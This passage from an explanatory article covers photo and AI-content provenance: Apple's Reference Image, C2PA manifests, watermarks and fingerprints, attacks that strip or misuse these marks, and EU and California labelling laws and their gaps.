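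A signature cannot show whether the camera photographed a street or a picture of a street on a screen. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reported that developers raised this objection soon after the launch, and Gregory notes that Apple has not specified whether its fraud checks look for photographs of screens. Sony's cameras use depth information to test whether the subject was three-dimensional, although Stout cautions that the test is sometimes inconclusive. The developers also pointed out that the photographer's anonymity depends on Apple's cloud. Apple lets outside experts inspect the software that processes the pictures, but a photographer who distrusts Apple cannot choose another company, whereas with C2PA many companies can issue certificates and build validators.

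Reference Image does much less than C2PA. It does not mark AI-generated media or record a series of edits, and it works on only two phone models. Even so, a picture desk that receives photographs from Sony cameras and iPhones now needs two ways of checking them. Before the launch, PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27* warned that Apple might create a separate silo. Publishers who were already waiting for the camera makers now have another reason to wait.

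The two systems could work together. An editing program could check a reference image and cite it in a C2PA manifest as the source of the finished picture. Websites could accept either signature as evidence that a camera took the picture. Apple has promised that other companies' viewers will be able to show reference images. Social platforms would still have to change how they handle uploads, because resizing and compressing a reference image would presumably break Apple's signature, as it breaks a hard binding.

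## Marks that survive copying, and laws that require them

A watermark can survive the resizing and compression that break a hard binding because it is part of the picture itself. It consists of changes to the pixels, or to the sound in a recording, that people can hardly notice but a matching decoder can read. Google's SynthID and Meta's Meta Seal both work this way. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (Nemecek, He and colleagues, 2026) describes SynthID's image version as a trained neural network that writes a string of bits into a finished picture. Pixel Seal, part of Meta's system, writes 256 bits, which is enough for an identifier but far too few for a list of edits, a signature and a certificate, so the watermark can only point to a manifest stored elsewhere.

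### Fetching a lost manifest

Suppose the generator that made the flooded street picture uses both methods. It writes an identifier into the pixels as a watermark before computing the hard binding, because the watermark changes the image data. It then signs the manifest, puts it in the file and saves a copy under the same identifier in an online database called a manifest store. The user uploads the picture, and the platform compresses it and strips the manifest. Someone who later checks the platform's copy finds no manifest in the file, but the decoder can still read the identifier, and the checking program uses it to fetch the saved manifest from the store.

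The program still has to check whether the saved manifest describes this exact picture, so it hashes the picture and compares the result with the hard binding. The hashes match if someone only deleted the manifest, but they differ if a platform has compressed the picture, just as they would if someone had tampered with it.

Young and colleagues assessed 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints, assuming that a secure cloud service had generated and signed the file. Twenty combinations gave high confidence. In each of these, either the file contained a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark led to a stored manifest with a matching hash. Their report advises companies that build checking tools to consider showing the public only these results and leaving weaker matches to forensic investigators.

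Under that advice, a checking tool would show no information about most pictures on a platform that compresses uploads, even after recovering their manifests. The platform could prevent this by signing its own copies, but then it would not need the watermark. The loss matters less for AI labels than for news photographs. A compressed copy of the flooded-street picture is still AI-generated, and Young and colleagues accept that a robust watermark can reliably carry such a simple statement. But a picture editor needs to know whether someone has painted a body into the water, and a surviving watermark cannot rule that out.

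If the watermark is missing too, the program can try a fingerprint. The generator computes one from a simplified, low-resolution version of the picture and saves it with the manifest. The checking program does the same with its copy and searches the database for a match. Nobody can strip a fingerprint, since it was never in the file, and it still matches after ordinary compression.

That tolerance is also why Young and colleagues rate fingerprints lower. A small edit can change what a picture means without changing its fingerprint, and two different pictures can have the same fingerprint, sometimes because an attacker made them match. A search may return several candidates for a person to compare by eye, so the database must also store thumbnails, which makes it more expensive. The report concludes that fingerprints cannot provide high confidence but are useful in manual investigations. For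 example, they can help to expose a watermark that someone has copied from one picture to another.

Attackers can also remove watermarks. Nemecek and colleagues cite the winning entry in a 2024 removal contest, which used generative AI to strip several kinds of watermark while keeping image quality high, and a mathematical proof that such methods work against a broad class of invisible watermarks. Young and colleagues expect the most capable attackers, such as governments, to defeat manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Watermarks are much better suited to the more common problem of platforms that discard manifests without meaning to deceive anyone.

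### When the marks mislead

An attacker can also leave the marks in place and use them to make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. Young and colleagues call this a "reversal" attack.

Someone who wanted to discredit a real photograph could make a trivial change to it with an AI tool. The tool would add an accurate record of the change, and a website that shortened the record to "AI-generated" would make the whole photograph look fake. Meta's "Made with AI" label had this effect on photographers' work in 2024, with no attacker involved. The report's remedy is to show viewers a thumbnail of the original and the area that changed. Those details come from the manifest, so a website that reads only a watermark cannot show them.

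An attacker could make an AI picture look genuine by removing its marks and signing it as a camera photograph with a stolen key. The defence is to revoke the key, but in Nikon's case validators failed to check for revocation.

Nemecek and colleagues produced misleading files without stealing a signing key. They generated 500 pictures with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL and gave each a watermark that identified it as AI-generated. They then signed the pictures with a manifest that recorded an edit in a photo program and left out the field for AI generation, which C2PA's specification makes optional. The manifests were valid, so someone who checked only the manifest would have had no reason to suspect that a picture was AI-generated.

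The researchers then wrote a program that reads both marks and compares them. It classified all 3,500 test images correctly, including copies they had compressed, cropped or put through a simulated screenshot. They knew of no checking system in use that made this comparison.

The experiment makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is. The researchers signed with a certificate they had made themselves, so a validator using C2PA's trust list would have reported an unknown signer. To avoid that, a forger would have to get a trusted editing program to sign the picture without recording where it came from. The perfect score also reflects favourable conditions, since the program had the right decoder and nobody had tried to remove the watermark. A platform making the same comparison would need access to a decoder for every major generator.

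### The European Union's rules for AI companies

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable form. The marks must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable, as far as technically feasible. The duty began on 2 August 2026 for new systems and on 2 December for those already on the market. Companies that break the rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Organisations that use AI to make deepfakes must also tell viewers.

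The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, published on 10 June, offers companies a voluntary way to show that they comply. No single technique meets all four requirements, so in most cases the Code calls for at least two layers of marking, signed metadata and an invisible watermark. *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists two exceptions where one layer is enough: AI built into a closed physical product, and plain text, which cannot carry metadata.

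The Code does not name C2PA, but IPTC argues that no other technology meets the Code's description of signed and time-stamped metadata. If IPTC is right, the unsigned field that Meta AI relied on in March would not satisfy the Code, which Meta has signed. Signatories also agree to keep a file's existing metadata marks, where feasible, when a user has their AI system transform it. A news photograph could then go through an AI editing tool without losing its provenance record.

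To address the shortage of decoders, another commitment requires signatories to make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027. Fact-checkers currently have to upload a suspicious picture to each AI company's tool in turn. Freshfields says signatories can use a common interface that sends each query to the right detector, put a public signpost in the content that names the detector, run a joint detector, or find something comparable.

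An attacker who can query a detector freely can learn how to remove or forge the watermark, so Young and colleagues recommend safeguards, such as multiple watermarks, before a company opens its detector to the public. The Code nevertheless requires detection to be free in principle, and it guarantees unlimited access for regulators, news media, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

The European Commission (2026) listed 266 signatories to the Code on 18 November, of which 103 had signed the section for AI providers. Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral are among them. Adobe, Amazon, Apple, Midjourney, Stability AI, TikTok and xAI are not on the list, although Adobe, Amazon and TikTok sit on C2PA's steering committee. Companies that have not signed have made no commitment under the Code to meet the February deadline. They may still mark content, because Article 50 binds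 them anyway and they can show compliance in other ways.

Social platforms have the weakest obligations, even though they lose most of the manifests. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that a platform that only distributes other people's content has no liability under the AI Act, but is "strongly encouraged" to preserve the marks. Meta must therefore mark the images its generator produces, but the AI Act does not require it to keep the mark when someone posts one of them on Instagram. The duty to disclose deepfakes does not cover people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. If a private user posts the picture of the flooded street, the only sign that it is AI-generated may be a mark that the platform is free to discard.

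The Digital Services Act, another EU law, may fill part of this gap. It requires the largest platforms to reduce systemic risks, and the Code encourages them to offer its AI icon when users upload content. But the law firm Slaughter and May (2026) doubts that offering the icon would protect a platform from enforcement over deepfakes. The firm also considers it unsettled who would be liable if someone removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it widely.

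### California's rules for platforms and cameras

California places duties on platforms and device makers as well as AI companies. Its AI Transparency Act, passed as SB 942 in 2024, took effect on 2 August 2026. It covered generators with more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026). Their providers had to put a hidden disclosure in every image, video and sound recording, let users add a visible label, and offer a free detection tool.

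Less than two months later, on 30 September, SB 1000 changed these rules with immediate effect. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) reports that the law now covers any generator publicly accessible in California, whatever its size. Providers no longer have to offer a visible label, but they must still include a hidden disclosure that identifies the provider, the system and the time of creation, either directly or through a link. They may also limit access to their checking tools to prevent malicious use, which partly addresses the concern about open decoders.

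The hidden disclosure must be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", to the extent technically feasible. Young and colleagues objected in January to this phrase, which was already in the Act, because skilled attackers can remove even the best watermarks. A court could read the feasibility clause as requiring only the best available technique, but then skilled attackers could still remove disclosures that comply with the law.

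The rules for platforms begin on 1 January 2027. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) added them to the Act for social networks, file-sharing services, mass-messaging services and search engines with more than two million monthly users. These platforms must detect provenance data, tell users whether it shows that AI or a camera made the content, and let them inspect the data. AB 853 also states that they "shall not, to the extent technically feasible, knowingly strip" provenance data or digital signatures that comply with widely adopted standards.

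AB 2713, signed on the same day as SB 1000, rewrote this section before it took effect. The text in GovBuddy's *AB 2713* (2026) keeps the ban on stripping and extends it to content that users download from the platform. It also clarifies that platforms need not keep or display personal information, so they can still delete a photographer's name or home location.

The effect of the ban will depend on how courts read it. A platform whose software drops metadata automatically might deny that it strips anything "knowingly", but that would be hard to maintain after the published tests. A better defence would be that preserving the metadata is not feasible. A platform that copies the old manifest into a resized picture has not stripped it, even though the manifest will fail validation, and the law does not explicitly require the platform to sign a new one.

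The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a court counted only days, a platform that ignored the law for a year would owe about $1.8 million, a small sum for the largest companies. The total would be far larger if the court counted each stripped file, but AB 853 is unclear on whether it could.

Young and colleagues object to the platform rules for a different reason. Platforms must show provenance data that follows a widely adopted standard, even if no one has signed it. Ordinary photo metadata can meet that test, and anyone can edit it. Someone could change the date on a real photograph of an old flood, and a platform might then display the false date as provenance. AB 2713 kept this test, so it leaves it to platforms to distinguish signed from unsigned data.

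Manufacturers of cameras, phones and voice recorders first produced for sale in California from 1 January 2028 must include a hidden disclosure by default and let users choose whether to include it. The disclosure records the manufacturer, the device and the time of capture. Again, the duty applies only where it is technically feasible and compliant with widely adopted standards. This could eventually do more to spread signed photographs than the camera makers' own programmes, but older devices will remain in use for years.

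### Unmarked pictures and their viewers

These laws help only if the generator adds a mark. Nemecek and colleagues cite a survey by Rijsbosch and colleagues in which 38% of AI image generators had adequate watermarking and 18% used C2PA-style labels. The survey came before the EU and Californian duties took effect, so the shares may have risen since.

Marking laws are harder to apply to models that people can download and run themselves. From January 2027, California will prohibit websites from knowingly offering AI systems that do not add the required disclosures, but a user can disable the marking step after downloading the model. Nemecek and colleagues turned off Stable Diffusion XL's built-in watermark in their experiment so that it would not interfere with their own. Young and colleagues expect malicious content from open models to carry no marks.

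The remaining option for such pictures is software that looks for traces of AI in the pixels. Microsoft's researchers estimate that their own detectors are about 95% accurate on pictures from known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. If that rate also holds for genuine photographs, the software would wrongly flag 50 in every 1,000. Young and colleagues cite tests in which off-the-shelf detectors performed much worse, and they warn that people will trust a good detector most in the cases where it fails. The EU Code makes such detection optional on the grounds that the technology is immature.

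Viewers also have to notice and understand a label. The Commission tested its icons on users in several EU countries before publishing them, and Freshfields reports that versions with an explicit word such as "modified" were significantly clearer and easier to notice. The tests do not show whether people who saw the icon judged the picture's truth more accurately, or what they assumed about pictures without an icon.

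Viewers who get used to labels may assume that an unlabelled picture is real. Young and colleagues, like the NSA, also worry that people will distrust anything without a credential. One of the questions they say still needs research is how people respond to a mixture of marked and unmarked media.

A missing label is currently weak evidence that a picture is genuine. Suppose half of 100 flood pictures are AI-generated, and platforms label a third of AI pictures, roughly the rate in Indicator's first audit, and never label a genuine one by mistake. About 83 pictures would have no label, and about 33 of those, or 40%, would be AI-generated. If platforms labelled 90% of AI pictures, the share would fall to about 9%. The chance would be higher for a picture that someone had a motive to fake, because people who want to deceive are the most likely to remove the marks or use a generator that adds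 none.
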